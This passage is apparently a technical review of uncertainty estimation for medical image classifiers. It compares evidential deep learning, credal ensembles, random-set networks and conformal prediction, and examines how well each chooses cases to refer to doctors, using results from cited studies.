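| Conformal set | Diagnoses | The correct diagnosis is in the set for at least, say, 90% of patients, if new patients resemble the calibration patients |

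For EDL, the condition on the credible interval is hard to meet, because the training loss largely determines the width of the Dirichlet distribution.

### What one label can check

A patient either has pneumonia or does not, so the label is 1 or 0. Because both values fall outside an output interval such as 0.55 to 0.85, the label can't show whether the interval was right.

Grouping patients provides a partial check on the intervals. Suppose 1,000 patients all get the interval 0.55 to 0.85. If every interval contains the patient's true probability, roughly 550 to 850 of them should have pneumonia. If only 400 do, many of the intervals are wrong. Even if 700 do, every interval could still be wrong, because half the patients might have a true probability of 0.4 and the other half 1.0.

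Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, asks whether intervals for the probability of a binary outcome, such as a diagnosis, can be valid without any assumptions about the data. Suppose 700 of 1,000 different X-rays come from pneumonia patients, with no visible pattern in which ones. Each patient may have had a 0.7 chance of pneumonia, or some undetected feature of each image could have settled the diagnosis, making every true probability 0 or 1. The labels look the same either way, but an interval of 0.6 to 0.8 contains every true probability in the first case and none in the second.

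Researchers can instead collect many labels for each image, predict a measurable quantity such as a tumour's volume, or predict a set of diagnoses and count how often it contains the recorded one. *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2024) points out that with repeated labels, the target is the distribution of expert opinion, not the unknown truth. Dermatologists often rank several possible conditions, so *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) has to convert these rankings into probabilities, and the resulting distribution of opinion can depend on how it does so.

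### Intervals from an ensemble

The simplest credal set comes from an ensemble the developer has already trained. If five networks give pneumonia probabilities of 0.55, 0.62, 0.70, 0.78 and 0.85, the interval runs from the lowest to the highest, 0.55 to 0.85. *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation in Classification* (2024) computes an interval this way for every diagnosis and forms the credal set from all the probability distributions that fit within the intervals.

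A stricter version, the convex hull, keeps only weighted averages of the members' outputs. Suppose one network assigns 0.20 to normal and 0.70 to pneumonia, and all the others assign less than 0.20 to normal. The intervals then allow a distribution with 0.20 for normal and 0.60 for pneumonia, but the hull does not. With only two diagnoses, the hull and the intervals are identical. Some methods discard the members furthest from the average before forming the hull, but *probly* (2026), a software library for these methods, keeps them all because earlier work found that this gave the best results.

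If a developer trains one more network in the same way as the M networks in an ensemble, its output falls within the ensemble's range with probability (M − 1)/(M + 1). This is because the new output is equally likely to take any rank among the M + 1 outputs, and it falls outside the range only if it is the lowest or the highest. The probability is 67% for five networks and 90% for 20, so the range of an ensemble should not be assumed to be a 95% interval, even for another network's output. The probability of containing the truth may be different, because all the networks can make the same mistake and leave the truth outside the range.

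In *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, Löhr, Mohr and colleagues (2025) measured how often several kinds of credal set contain the distribution of human labels. They used the repeated labels for CIFAR-10 and for QualityMRI, in which radiologists rated the quality of 310 MRI images. Each ensemble had 20 members. In the table, coverage is the share of images for which the set contained the whole distribution of labels, and width is the average width of the intervals.

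| Method | MRI coverage | MRI width | CIFAR-10 coverage | CIFAR-10 width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest to highest member | 35.5% | 0.39 | 45.0% | 0.04 |
| Credal deep ensemble | 18.8% | 0.21 | 9.4% | 0.001 |
| Relative likelihood, α = 1 | 50.0% | 0.47 | 49.8% | 0.05 |
| Relative likelihood, α = 0.8 | 61.3% | 0.58 | 58.1% | 0.11 |
| Relative likelihood, α = 0.2 | 79.6% | 0.74 | 75.4% | 0.23 |

The simple ensemble intervals did not contain the radiologists' distribution for almost two thirds of the MRI images. A value placed at random between 0 and 1 would fall inside an interval 0.39 wide about 39% of the time, so 35.5% coverage is no evidence that the intervals were well placed. The task was hard for these networks, and many members of the relative-likelihood ensemble with α = 1 were right on little more than half of the images. The CIFAR-10 intervals were much more informative, reaching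 45% coverage with a width of only 0.04.

### Training the members to differ

Members of an ordinary ensemble tend to agree because each one fits the training data as well as it can. Löhr and colleagues instead include networks that fit somewhat less well. A model's relative likelihood is the probability it gives to the training labels, divided by the probability that the best model gives them. Suppose six out of ten similar patients have pneumonia. A probability of 0.6 fits best, and 0.5 has a relative likelihood of

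$$\frac{0.5^{10}}{0.6^6\times 0.4^4}=0.82$$

A threshold of α = 0.8 therefore keeps 0.5 as plausible, while α = 0.9 rejects it. To build the ensemble, the researchers stop training each network at a different relative likelihood between α and 1. Each network starts with a strong bias towards one class, so together they initially cover almost every distribution, and the set of predicted distributions shrinks as they learn. Lowering α raises coverage but widens the intervals. No value of α guarantees a particular coverage, so a developer who wants 90% needs images with repeated labels to choose α.

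In a credal deep ensemble, an earlier method, each network outputs a lower and an upper probability for every class. Training fits the upper probabilities to all the images and the lower ones to the half of each batch with the highest loss. This training also brings the two bounds closer together, which explains the tiny intervals on CIFAR-10.

Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, train each ordinary softmax network in an ensemble on a different share of the hardest images in each batch (50%, 62.5%, 75%, 87.5% and 100% for five members). Hard images may come from groups that are rare in the training data but common elsewhere, so the members' disagreement should partly reflect how much the answer would change in a different population. With 20 members trained on CIFAR-10, the ensemble detected images from five other collections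 with AUROCs of 0.911 to 0.974, compared with 0.889 to 0.948 for a plain deep ensemble.

Their medical test used microscope images of tissue. The networks were trained on images from three centres that used one make of scanner and tested on images from two centres that used other makes. Discarding the most uncertain images raised accuracy more with the new method than with a plain ensemble. With the credal deep ensemble, accuracy fell as more images were discarded, which means the discarded images were classified correctly more often than those kept. The test measured how well uncertainty separated wrong predictions from right ones, so it does not show whether any of the intervals contained the true probabilities.

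Two newer methods need only one trained network. In *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026) add a constant to one diagnosis's logit, first up, then down, until the relative likelihood drops to α. On CIFAR-10, the method's trade-off between coverage and width was as good as or better than that of several credal ensembles. But, as with temperature scaling, the same constants apply to every image. If they are +0.5 and −0.5, every image with a softmax probability of 0.70 gets an interval of 0.59 to 0.79, however unfamiliar the image is.

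Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, weight each training image by its closeness to the new one in the network's feature space, then add up the weights for each diagnosis. These sums act as counts of similar cases. With two diagnoses and α = 0.15, a count of 6 out of 10 for pneumonia gives an interval of 0.30 to 0.85, and 600 out of 1,000 gives 0.57 to 0.63. With no similar images, the interval runs from 0 to 1. Unlike EDL's evidence, these counts grow with the number of similar training images, but they depend on the learned features, as prototype-based classifiers do.

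### Random-set networks

A random-set network outputs a belief for sets of diagnoses as well as for single ones. *Random-Set Neural Networks* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2023) gives each set a target of 1 if it contains the correct diagnosis and 0 otherwise. For a pneumonia X-ray, the targets are 1 for "pneumonia", 0 for "heart failure" and 1 for "pneumonia or heart failure". If the network outputs beliefs of 0.5, 0 and 0.8, subtracting the beliefs in the two single diagnoses from the belief in the pair leaves a mass of 0.3 on the pair, a kind of partial evidence that EDL cannot represent.

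A hundred classes can form about 10^30 sets, so the network uses only a small number of them. To choose them, the developer runs the training images through an existing network, compresses the resulting features to three dimensions and fits an ellipsoid around each class. The network's outputs are the single classes and the sets of classes whose ellipsoids overlap most.

The targets do not train the network to represent ignorance. Suppose 70% of patients with a certain appearance have pneumonia and 30% have heart failure. If training uses a standard loss such as cross-entropy for each output, the best beliefs are 0.7 for pneumonia, 0.3 for heart failure and 1 for the pair. The two single diagnoses account for all of the pair's belief, so no mass is left on the pair itself. That is right for a well-studied appearance, but the best outputs are the same whether the training set contains ten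 such patients or 10,000. Any mass on the pair comes from imperfect learning, which may or may not correspond to a lack of data.

Manchingal and colleagues report that a random-set network was more accurate and better at detecting unfamiliar images than several Bayesian and ensemble methods, on digits and everyday photographs. On two digits altered to fool the classifier, an ordinary network gave wrong answers with 99% and 97% confidence, while the random-set network's confidence was 33% and 48%. These results are encouraging, but the experiments used no medical images and did not test whether the credal sets contain the true distribution.

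### When an evidential network can name one diagnosis

Interval dominance is a rule for turning intervals into a diagnosis or a shortlist. It removes a diagnosis if the lowest possible probability of another one is higher than its own highest possible probability. In EDL, the lowest value for diagnosis j is its belief $b_j$, and the highest value for diagnosis k is $b_k+u$. The rule therefore returns j alone only if

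$$b_j > b_k+u \quad\text{for every other diagnosis } k$$

Since $b_k=e_k/S$ and $u=K/S$, multiplying both sides by S gives

$$e_j > e_k+K$$

One diagnosis needs a lead of more than three units of evidence over each of the others when there are three diagnoses, and more than 14 units when there are 14.

| Evidence for pneumonia, heart failure, normal | Probability of pneumonia | Answer |
|---|---|---|
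| 2, 0, 0 | 0.60 | All three |
| 17, 0, 0 | 0.90 | Pneumonia |
| 17, 15, 0 | 0.51 | Pneumonia or heart failure |
| 52, 48, 0 | 0.51 | Pneumonia |

The last two images have the same probability of pneumonia, but the rule gives a single disease for the one with more evidence. Even if that probability is exactly right, this answer will be wrong for about 49% of such patients. Interval dominance gives a longer list when the network has little evidence, but not necessarily when the leading diagnoses are almost equally likely, so a hospital would need another rule for ambiguous images.

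The penalty weight λ, which the developer sets, also affects the answer. For the losses that Shen and colleagues analysed, the ideal evidence for a diagnosis is η/λ, where η is the diagnosis's true share among similar patients. The condition then becomes $\eta_j-\eta_k>K\lambda$. With three diagnoses, pneumonia must be more than 30 percentage points more likely than each alternative if λ = 0.1, but only more than 3 points if λ = 0.01.

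### Intervals for tumour volume

A tumour's volume is easier to check than a probability because a radiologist can measure it. Guennoun, Nedelec and colleagues (2026), in *Segmenting with confidence through uncertainty quantification for brain tumor imaging*, used 1,655 MRI scans from 788 patients to train evidential networks to outline meningiomas, a common type of brain tumour, rather than diagnose them.

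Each system was an ensemble of five evidential networks, either all of one design or of three different designs. For every voxel, each network outputs a distribution over the probability of tumour, and the system draws 1,000 values from the five distributions combined. The lower end of the volume interval is the total volume of voxels for which at least 97.5% of these values are above 0.5. The upper end is the total volume of voxels for which at least 2.5% are above 0.5.

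The comparison method was Monte Carlo dropout at two dropout rates. The table shows how often the nominal 95% intervals contained the volume of the reference outline.

| Method | 68 test scans, same hospital | 353 patients, another hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential ensemble, one design | 87% | 60.6% |
| Evidential ensemble, mixed designs | 93% | 72.8% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, two settings | 66% and 72% | 17.6% to 20.7% |

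The evidential ensembles were clearly better than dropout at both hospitals. Their intervals were wider, but dropout's were too narrow. The gap between 87% and 93% is only about four scans, so it is weak evidence for mixing designs. At the second hospital, even the best intervals missed more than a quarter of the volumes. Guennoun and colleagues note that those scans had the skull digitally removed, which may explain part of the drop.

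The study can't show that evidential training caused the better coverage, because the evidential networks were also ensembled. The researchers trained a plain ensemble of five networks too, but reported only how well its outlines matched the reference, not the coverage of its intervals. Its coverage matters because disagreement between networks could by itself produce much of the interval. Each network supplies about a fifth of the 1,000 values, so a voxel becomes uncertain if one network puts more than an eighth of its distribution on the opposite side of 0.5 from the other four. A plain ensemble could flag the same voxel if one of its networks disagreed with the others.

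### Conformal prediction sets

Of the four approaches, only conformal prediction has a guarantee that does not require the model to be right. It works with any classifier, including softmax and EDL. In the common split version, the developer sets aside labelled calibration images and gives each one a score, such as one minus the probability the classifier gave to the correct diagnosis. With 99 calibration images and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. For a new patient, the prediction set contains every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the threshold.

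If the new patient is like the calibration patients, the score of the correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any rank among the 100. It is therefore one of the 90 smallest with a probability of at least 90%. In general,

$$P\big(Y\in C(X)\big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

where Y is the correct diagnosis, C(X) is the set for image X and α is the permitted error rate. The only assumption is exchangeability, as *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) explains. This means that shuffling the calibration and new cases would not change their joint probability. A poor classifier also satisfies the guarantee, but its sets are large.

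The guarantee holds on average across patients, and *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that it may not hold for subgroups. Suppose 900 of 1,000 people are healthy and 100 are ill. If the sets contain the correct answer for 873 of the healthy people and 27 of the ill, coverage is 90% overall, but 97% for the healthy and 27% for the ill. At a clinic where half the patients are ill and all else is equal, the same software's overall coverage falls to 62%. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) demonstrates this failure by changing the mix of diagnoses in a test set.

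Images from the same patient can also undermine the guarantee. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) calibrated on 1,282 cell images from only about six patients. Cells from one patient tend to look alike, so these images provide much less information than images from 1,282 separate patients would. Coverage on 16 other patients was still 94.2%, close to the nominal 95%.

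Coverage fell further in a skin-lesion study, *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*. The target was 90%, and the sets contained the correct diagnosis for 90.4% of test images from the original source but only 84.2% from an outside collection. The average set grew from 1.56 to 1.89 diagnoses on the harder outside images, but not enough to keep coverage at the target. The study used a separate threshold for each diagnosis, which protects against a change in how common the diagnoses are, so the drop probably came from differences in the images or their labels.

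Recalibrating on local patients can restore coverage, but it can also make predictions less specific. For one network in *Noise-aware dynamic convolution for improved generalizability of retinal disease diagnosis*, coverage on an outside dataset was 75.4% with the original thresholds and 95.4% after recalibration on 10% of that dataset's labelled images. The share of images with a single diagnosis fell from 94.8% to 20.7%.

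## Do evidential scores choose better cases to refer to a doctor?

An ignorance mass can help a hospital choose which images a doctor should read even if its value is inaccurate, as long as the software misdiagnoses images with higher ignorance masses more often. The theoretical objections to EDL therefore do not settle whether its ignorance mass is a good referral score.

### Setting the threshold

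A referral rule compares each image's uncertainty score with a threshold. The software diagnoses images that score at or below the threshold, and a doctor reads the rest. The developer chooses the threshold using labelled images that were not used in training, and keeps a separate set for the final test.

Suppose the developer wants an error rate of at most 10% on the images that the software keeps. The developer ranks 1,000 held-out images from most to least certain. The top 600 include 48 errors (8%), the top 700 include 70 (10%) and the top 800 include 104 (13%). The developer therefore sets the threshold at the score of the 700th image and keeps it fixed for new images.

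If the error rate estimated from 700 images is 10%, the true rate could easily be 8% or 12%. Choosing the threshold on the test images hides this uncertainty, because the developer can pick whichever threshold happened to work best on them. A hospital with few available doctors might instead fix the share of images it refers and accept the resulting error rate.

### When a low ignorance mass hides a likely error

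An EDL network's own estimate of its chance of error is one minus its confidence, c. The formulas for belief and ignorance split this estimate into two parts:

$$1-c=\frac{K-1}{K}\,u+\sum_{k\neq \text{top}} b_k$$

where "top" is the diagnosis the network chooses. The first part comes from ignorance and the second from belief in other diagnoses. A rule that ranks images by u alone leaves out the second part. The table shows the effect on four images with three possible diagnoses. It also includes the total variance of the Dirichlet distribution, another common referral score.

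| Image | Evidence | Ignorance mass | Dirichlet variance | Estimated chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous but well studied | 150, 147, 0 | 0.01 | 0.0017 | 0.50 |
| Clear and familiar | 97, 0, 0 | 0.03 | 0.0004 | 0.02 |
| Clear but less familiar | 17, 0, 0 | 0.15 | 0.0088 | 0.10 |
| Unfamiliar | 1, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 0.1250 | 0.50 |

The ambiguous image has the lowest ignorance mass, even though its diagnosis is about as likely to be wrong as right. If the hospital refers the two images with the highest ignorance masses, the software keeps the ambiguous image and has an expected error rate of 26%. Referring the two images with the lowest confidence instead reduces the expected error rate to 6%. Judged by Dirichlet variance, the ambiguous image also appears safer than the less familiar one.

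If each image has evidence for only one diagnosis, the second part of the formula is zero, and ignorance and confidence rank the images identically. The rankings can differ only when some images have conflicting evidence, which the ignorance mass does not measure. The ignorance mass can still help a hospital decide what to do with a referred image. A doctor may recognise an image that is unfamiliar to the model at once, while an image with conflicting evidence may need another test.

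This failure occurs when the ignorance mass measures what the network does not know, as intended. At full weight, the original EDL penalty gives ambiguous images a high ignorance mass. This makes the mass a worse measure of what the network does not know, but a better score for choosing which cases to refer.

### Early evidential work on chest X-rays

Researchers began using ignorance mass to refer chest X-rays soon after EDL was introduced. In *Quantifying and Leveraging Classification Uncertainty for Chest Radiograph Assessment*, Ghesu, Georgescu and colleagues (2019) trained EDL networks to detect individual findings, and marked images above an uncertainty threshold "Do not know for sure; process case manually". On 565 X-rays from a cancer screening trial, the average AUROC over five findings was 0.86 for all images, 0.91 after removing the most uncertain 25% and 0.93 after removing the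 most uncertain half.

They describe the ignorance mass as "orthogonal" to the predicted probability, but the two are closely linked. With two possible answers, an ignorance mass of 0.90 forces the probability to lie between 0.45 and 0.55. One of their sample images has this mass and a probability of 0.45. Removing the images with the highest ignorance masses therefore removes many with probabilities near 0.5, and an ordinary classifier could also be used to remove images with probabilities in that range.

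An extended version of the work, *Quantifying and Leveraging Predictive Uncertainty for Medical Image Assessment* (Ghesu, Georgescu and colleagues, 2020), made that comparison for one finding, fluid around the lungs. The researchers removed the images to which an ordinary network gave probabilities near 0.5, and concluded that probability alone was not an effective basis for rejecting images. But for a rare finding, the best cut-off between "present" and "absent" may be far below 0.5, in which case removing images around 0.5 would leave in many of the hardest ones. The researchers also found no significant difference in average performance between one evidential network trained with dropout and an ensemble of five.

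### A Dirichlet distribution fitted to an ensemble

A more recent study obtains a Dirichlet distribution without any evidential training. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, train many ordinary softmax networks, run an image through all of them and find the Dirichlet distribution that matches the mean and spread of their outputs. If diagnosis k has a mean probability $\mu_k$ and a variance $\sigma_k^2$ across the networks, the strength of the distribution is

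$$S_k=\frac{\mu_k(1-\mu_k)}{\sigma_k^2}-1$$

They average this value over the diagnoses to get S and set each parameter to $\alpha_k=\mu_k S$. If five networks give pneumonia probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.40, the mean is 0.74 and S is about 2.5, so the parameters are 1.9 for pneumonia and 0.7 for no pneumonia. In EDL, a parameter below 1 would mean negative evidence, so this distribution does not always correspond to a set of belief masses. They rank images by the distribution's total variance instead of an ignorance mass.

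The researchers tested calibration on everyday photographs, skin images and retinal images, but tested referral only on the skin images. These came from DermaMNIST, a dataset of 10,015 images of seven conditions. The ensemble had 50 networks. For comparison, the researchers chose the EDL variants with the best and worst calibration on these images. The better-calibrated variant turns logits into evidence with an exponential function, and the other uses the expected log loss. The researchers set a threshold for each method, aiming for a 10% error rate on a held-out set, and applied it unchanged to 1,002 test images. The last two rows of the table are calculated from their counts.

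| | Ensemble Dirichlet | EDL, log loss | EDL, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all images | 79.7% | 76.0% | 75.1% |
| Images kept | 701 (70%) | 634 (63%) | 559 (56%) |
| Accuracy on kept images | 89.9% | 91.3% | 91.4% |
| Share of errors referred | 65% | 77% | 81% |
| Share of correct diagnoses referred | 21% | 24% | 32% |

The ensemble kept the most images, mainly because it made fewer mistakes to begin with. This does not show that it ranked its errors better, since the log-loss EDL network referred a much larger share of its errors than the ensemble did and only a slightly larger share of its correct diagnoses. Both EDL thresholds were also stricter than necessary on the test images, so the EDL networks could have kept more images and still met the 10% target. However, the ensemble handled rare conditions better. Its F1 score on kept images, which combines missed cases and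 false alarms, was 0.63, compared with 0.43 and 0.52 for the EDL networks.

Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki also applied the referral procedure to 50 softmax networks that differed only in their random starting points. At the same 10% error rate, these networks kept between 56% and 69% of the images. The log-loss EDL network falls within this range and the exponential one just below it, so the results are little evidence that EDL refers better or worse than a single softmax network. If each method is trained only once, a 13-point difference could come entirely from chance. The 50-network ensemble kept only slightly more images than the best single network, although a developer can't know in advance which network that will be. The comparison did not include an ensemble that ranks images by its ordinary average confidence, so we can't tell whether fitting a Dirichlet distribution helped.

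EDL can also fail completely as a referral score. A network trained on the 100 categories of CIFAR-100 without gradually increasing the penalty learned to output huge, equal amounts of evidence for every category. Its accuracy fell to 1%, which is chance level, while the average strength rose to about 10 million. An ignorance mass computed from that strength would be about 0.00001, and the Dirichlet variance was almost zero for both right and wrong answers. The calibration error was only 0.0025, better than the successfully trained network's 0.075, because the failed network's confidence of about 1% matched its accuracy.

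### Retinal scans and blood cells

The skin study did not use AURC, the standard measure of ranking, which averages the error rate over all possible shares of kept images. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) reports AURC for an evidential classifier, a deep ensemble and softmax entropy, among other methods. The paper proposes its own method, egRUE, which trains a network to reconstruct its input and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of uncertainty, giving more weight to errors in the features that matter most to the diagnosis. The evidential classifier and the ensemble were both baselines, so the researchers had no obvious reason to favour either, but they may have tuned both less carefully than egRUE.

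On blood-cell images, the AURC was 0.139 for egRUE, 0.204 for the ensemble, 0.223 for the evidential classifier and 0.306 for softmax entropy. The ensemble and the evidential classifier differ by less than the reported spread of the ensemble's results, 0.034. The evidential classifier's uncertainty scores correlated more strongly with the loss on each image than the ensemble's did, at 0.38 against 0.22. On retinal OCT scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section, the ensemble detected errors better than the evidential classifier, with an AUROC of 0.757 against 0.624.

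These figures combine two problems, detecting the classifier's mistakes and detecting images from a second source. Half of the blood-cell test images came from a second source, as did 618 of the 1,618 retinal scans. If a classifier makes most of its mistakes on those images, a score can do well just by separating the two sources. The egRUE score separated the blood-cell sources almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997, which may explain much of its lead. A hospital that uses one scanner would not benefit from that ability on its everyday images.

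Wang and colleagues also tested whether each score was higher for unfamiliar images than for retinal scans like those used in training. The table gives the AUROC.

| Score | Same conditions, other source | Unseen retinal diseases | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential classifier | 0.633 | 0.669 | 0.760 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.739 | 0.497 | 0.900 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.674 | 0.386 | 0.826 |
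| egRUE | 0.961 | 0.977 | 1.000 |

The evidential classifier beat the ensemble only on unseen retinal diseases, arguably the most important of the three tests for a clinic. The ensemble was at chance level there, and softmax entropy was worse than chance because it tended to be lower for unseen diseases than for familiar scans. But with an AUROC of 0.669, the evidential classifier would still fail to flag many scans of unseen diseases. The ensemble did much better on the blood-cell task, detecting unseen types of bone marrow cell with an AUROC of 0.943.

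The evidential classifier took 1.4 milliseconds per image, about the same as softmax entropy, while the ensemble took 10.3. But a faster network can still cost the hospital more if it sends more images to doctors. In the ultrasound audit by Song and colleagues, EDL training gave worse AURC than ordinary training on both datasets, although the audit ranked images by softmax confidence, not ignorance mass.

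### Deciding who needs another scan

Uncertainty can also trigger a further test instead of a doctor's review. *Reducing inference cost of Alzheimer's disease identification using an uncertainty-aware ensemble* (Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee, 2025) used it to decide which patients should have a PET scan. PET can reveal Alzheimer's disease before MRI does, but it is expensive and exposes the patient to radiation. A network first makes a diagnosis from the volumes of 138 brain regions measured on MRI. If its uncertainty is high, a second network makes the diagnosis from both scans.

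The researchers trained the networks on 180 people and tested them on 228, all of whom had already had both scans. One pair of networks used EDL and another pair used Monte Carlo dropout. The simple rule refers a patient whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The second rule refers a patient whose features are closer to the average for high-uncertainty training patients than to the average for low-uncertainty ones. The last column of the table is the accuracy we would expect from scanning the same number of patients chosen at random.

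| Method | MRI only | Both scans for everyone | PET scans avoided | Accuracy with the rule | Expected with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, simple threshold | 0.850 | 0.873 | 92% | 0.883 | 0.852 |
| Dropout, feature comparison | 0.850 | 0.873 | 54% | 0.873 | 0.861 |
| EDL, simple threshold | 0.851 | 0.908 | 61% | 0.890 | 0.873 |
| EDL, feature comparison | 0.851 | 0.908 | 42% | 0.903 | 0.884 |

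The 92% saving in the paper's abstract comes from dropout, not EDL. Both EDL rules were more accurate than the dropout rules, but they needed PET scans for 39% and 58% of patients, compared with 8% for the simple dropout rule. All four rules did better than random choice, by about three to seven patients out of 228. These differences are too small to establish which score is better, and the dropout and EDL networks also differed in their predictions, not just their uncertainty scores.

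The thresholds may also have been chosen too favourably. Hagos and colleagues compared thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported the best savings in scans, without describing a separate set of patients for choosing the threshold. A threshold fixed in advance would probably save fewer scans or be less accurate on new patients. They also acknowledge that the MRI network may make high-confidence predictions for some patients who still need a PET scan, and they propose comparing its referrals with clinicians'.

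### A fixed rule on a second dataset

Sadib and colleagues set thresholds much more rigorously in their thyroid ultrasound study. They did not test EDL, but their results show how well competing methods choose cases to refer. In each of five rounds, they used 3,000 images to train an ensemble, 400 to decide when to stop training, 200 to calibrate it and 400 to set the referral thresholds. They then tested the complete referral rule on 1,000 other images.

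Their rule uses both disagreement and probability. It first refers the images on which the networks disagree most, using a cutoff that 80% of the threshold-setting images pass. For the remaining images, it advises against a biopsy if the probability of cancer is low and recommends one if the probability is high. It refers the images in between, which catches ambiguous images on which all the networks agree. The researchers set the two probability thresholds so that at least 98% of the nodules it advised against biopsying would be benign and at least 95% of those it recommended for biopsy would be malignant.

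The table shows results on the original dataset and a second dataset, with the disagreement threshold set the same way for both.

| | Original dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| No biopsy suggested | 443 (9%) | 6 (1%) |
| Biopsy recommended | 3,000 (60%) | 221 (36%) |
| Referred to a radiologist | 1,557 (31%) | 387 (63%) |
| Malignant among recommended biopsies | 95% | 62% |

On the original dataset, the rule advised against a biopsy for only 14 of 3,574 malignant nodules. On the second dataset, it advised against only six biopsies, none of them for malignant nodules. But more than a third of the biopsies it recommended would have been for benign nodules, far above the 5% that the thresholds were supposed to allow. The stricter rule chosen for the main external test referred even more images, 83.7%, and still only 77% of the biopsies it recommended would have been for malignant nodules.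 The second dataset's lower share of malignant nodules explains some of the drop from the original results. The researchers calculate that if only 5% of nodules were malignant, just 29% of the recommended biopsies would find cancer, even if the software performed as well on benign and malignant nodules as it did on the original dataset.

The thresholds were unstable even within the original dataset. The highest cancer probability for advising against a biopsy ranged from 0.01 to 0.38 across the five rounds, and the share of images referred ranged from 23% to 39%. The thresholds were set on only 400 images, so they depended heavily on the few benign-looking nodules in that set.

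The study also found that confidence ranked errors better than ensemble disagreement did, even when the confidence came from a single calibrated softmax network. Ranking images by the disagreement among five networks gave an AURC of 0.045 (lower is better). Ranking them by the ensemble's confidence gave 0.031, and ranking them by a single network's confidence gave 0.032 on average. An evidential score needs to beat single-network confidence, but few studies include this comparison.

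### When doctors also make mistakes

Most referral studies remove the referred images and report the accuracy on the rest. Mahin and Li did this in a simulation with their evidential skin-lesion classifier. Accuracy rose from 92.4% on all the images to 95.1% after removing the most uncertain 10% and 98.2% after removing 20%. But the patients behind the removed images still need a diagnosis. If the software keeps a share q of the images with an error rate r, and doctors have an error rate d on the others, the error rate for all patients is

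$$q\,r+(1-q)\,d$$

Readers can't work out d from r alone. If 20% of the skin lesions were referred and doctors misdiagnosed 10% of those, overall accuracy would be 96.6%. If doctors misdiagnosed 31%, it would be 92.4%, the same as with no referral, because the software was also wrong on about 31% of the referred lesions. Referral therefore reduces errors only if doctors do better than the software on these lesions.

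Doctors' average accuracy is a poor guide to d, because images that confuse software are often hard for people too. Ghesu and colleagues had four radiologists reread 689 chest X-rays and agree on a label for each. The average ignorance mass was 0.41 for images whose original label the radiologists changed and 0.16 for the others. Some of the original labels were wrong only because software had misread a written report, but others involved subtle or unusual signs of disease. Ghesu and colleagues also cite a study in which nine radiologists detected only 50% of the abnormalities on chest X-rays on average.

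Doctors' errors can also change which method looks best. The table applies the formula to the skin images of Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki and shows the total errors among the 1,002 test images, assuming that doctors have the same error rate whichever method refers the images.

| Doctors' error rate on referred images | Ensemble Dirichlet | EDL, log loss | EDL, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71 | 55 | 48 |
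| 10% | 101 | 92 | 92 |
| 20% | 131 | 129 | 137 |
| 30% | 161 | 165 | 181 |

If doctors diagnose every referred image correctly, the exponential EDL network leads to the fewest errors because it refers the most images. If they misdiagnose 30% of the referred images, it leads to the most errors. These figures also don't account for the doctors' time, and the exponential network sends them 443 images, compared with 301 from the ensemble.

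Retrospective studies rarely include doctors' readings of the referred cases. Sadib and colleagues had no radiologist readings for their referred thyroid images, so they list those images separately and do not count them as correctly diagnosed.

### Learning to defer

All of these rules ask only whether the software is likely to be wrong. Learning to defer also asks whether the doctor is likely to be right. If mistakes are equally costly, the best rule refers an image x when

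$$P(\text{doctor is right}\mid x)-\text{cost of referral} > \max_k P(Y=k\mid x)$$

where Y is the correct diagnosis. The cost of referral converts the doctor's time into the same units as accuracy.

Suppose a hospital can refer only one of two chest X-rays to a doctor. The first shows a faint shadow, which the software and the doctor each have a 55% chance of diagnosing correctly. The second shows an unusual form of tuberculosis, which the software has an 80% chance of diagnosing correctly and the doctor 98%. A rule based on uncertainty refers the first X-ray, which doesn't improve the chance of a correct diagnosis. Learning to defer refers the second, which raises that chance by 18 percentage points.

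Learning such a rule requires a doctor's own diagnosis for each training image as well as the correct one. A simple version trains a second model to predict when the doctor will be right, then compares its output with the classifier's confidence. Other versions train the classifier and the referral decision together, so the classifier can specialize in images that doctors find difficult and need not be accurate on those it will refer.

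None of the referral studies above trained its rule on doctors' answers. Collecting those answers is expensive, and a rule learned from one group of radiologists may work poorly for another. Calibration also matters more for such a rule, because it compares two probabilities instead of only ranking images by one score. An underconfident EDL network would refer too many images even if its ranking were perfect. If a disease is absent from the training data, the system has no examples of how well the software or the doctor diagnoses it, so a hospital would still need a separate way to detect unfamiliar images.

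## Do evidential outputs hold up on new hospitals, poor images and unseen diseases?

An ignorance mass seems best suited to detecting unfamiliar images, because softmax confidence does not necessarily drop on them. But a classifier moved to a new hospital may face several kinds of change at once. Its ignorance mass can respond only to changes that alter the image, because the network computes the mass from the image alone.

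### Which changes can an image reveal?

| Change | Example | Can the ignorance mass respond? |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded image | Blur, noise, poor staining | Yes, if the damage removes features that the network counts as evidence |
| New scanner or patient group | Another make of retinal camera | Yes, if the difference affects the network's features |
| Changed labelling habits | One hospital reports small amounts of fluid around the lungs, another does not | No, because the images are the same |
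| Unseen disease | Tuberculosis, after training only on pneumonia patients and healthy people | Yes, if the disease does not resemble a known one |

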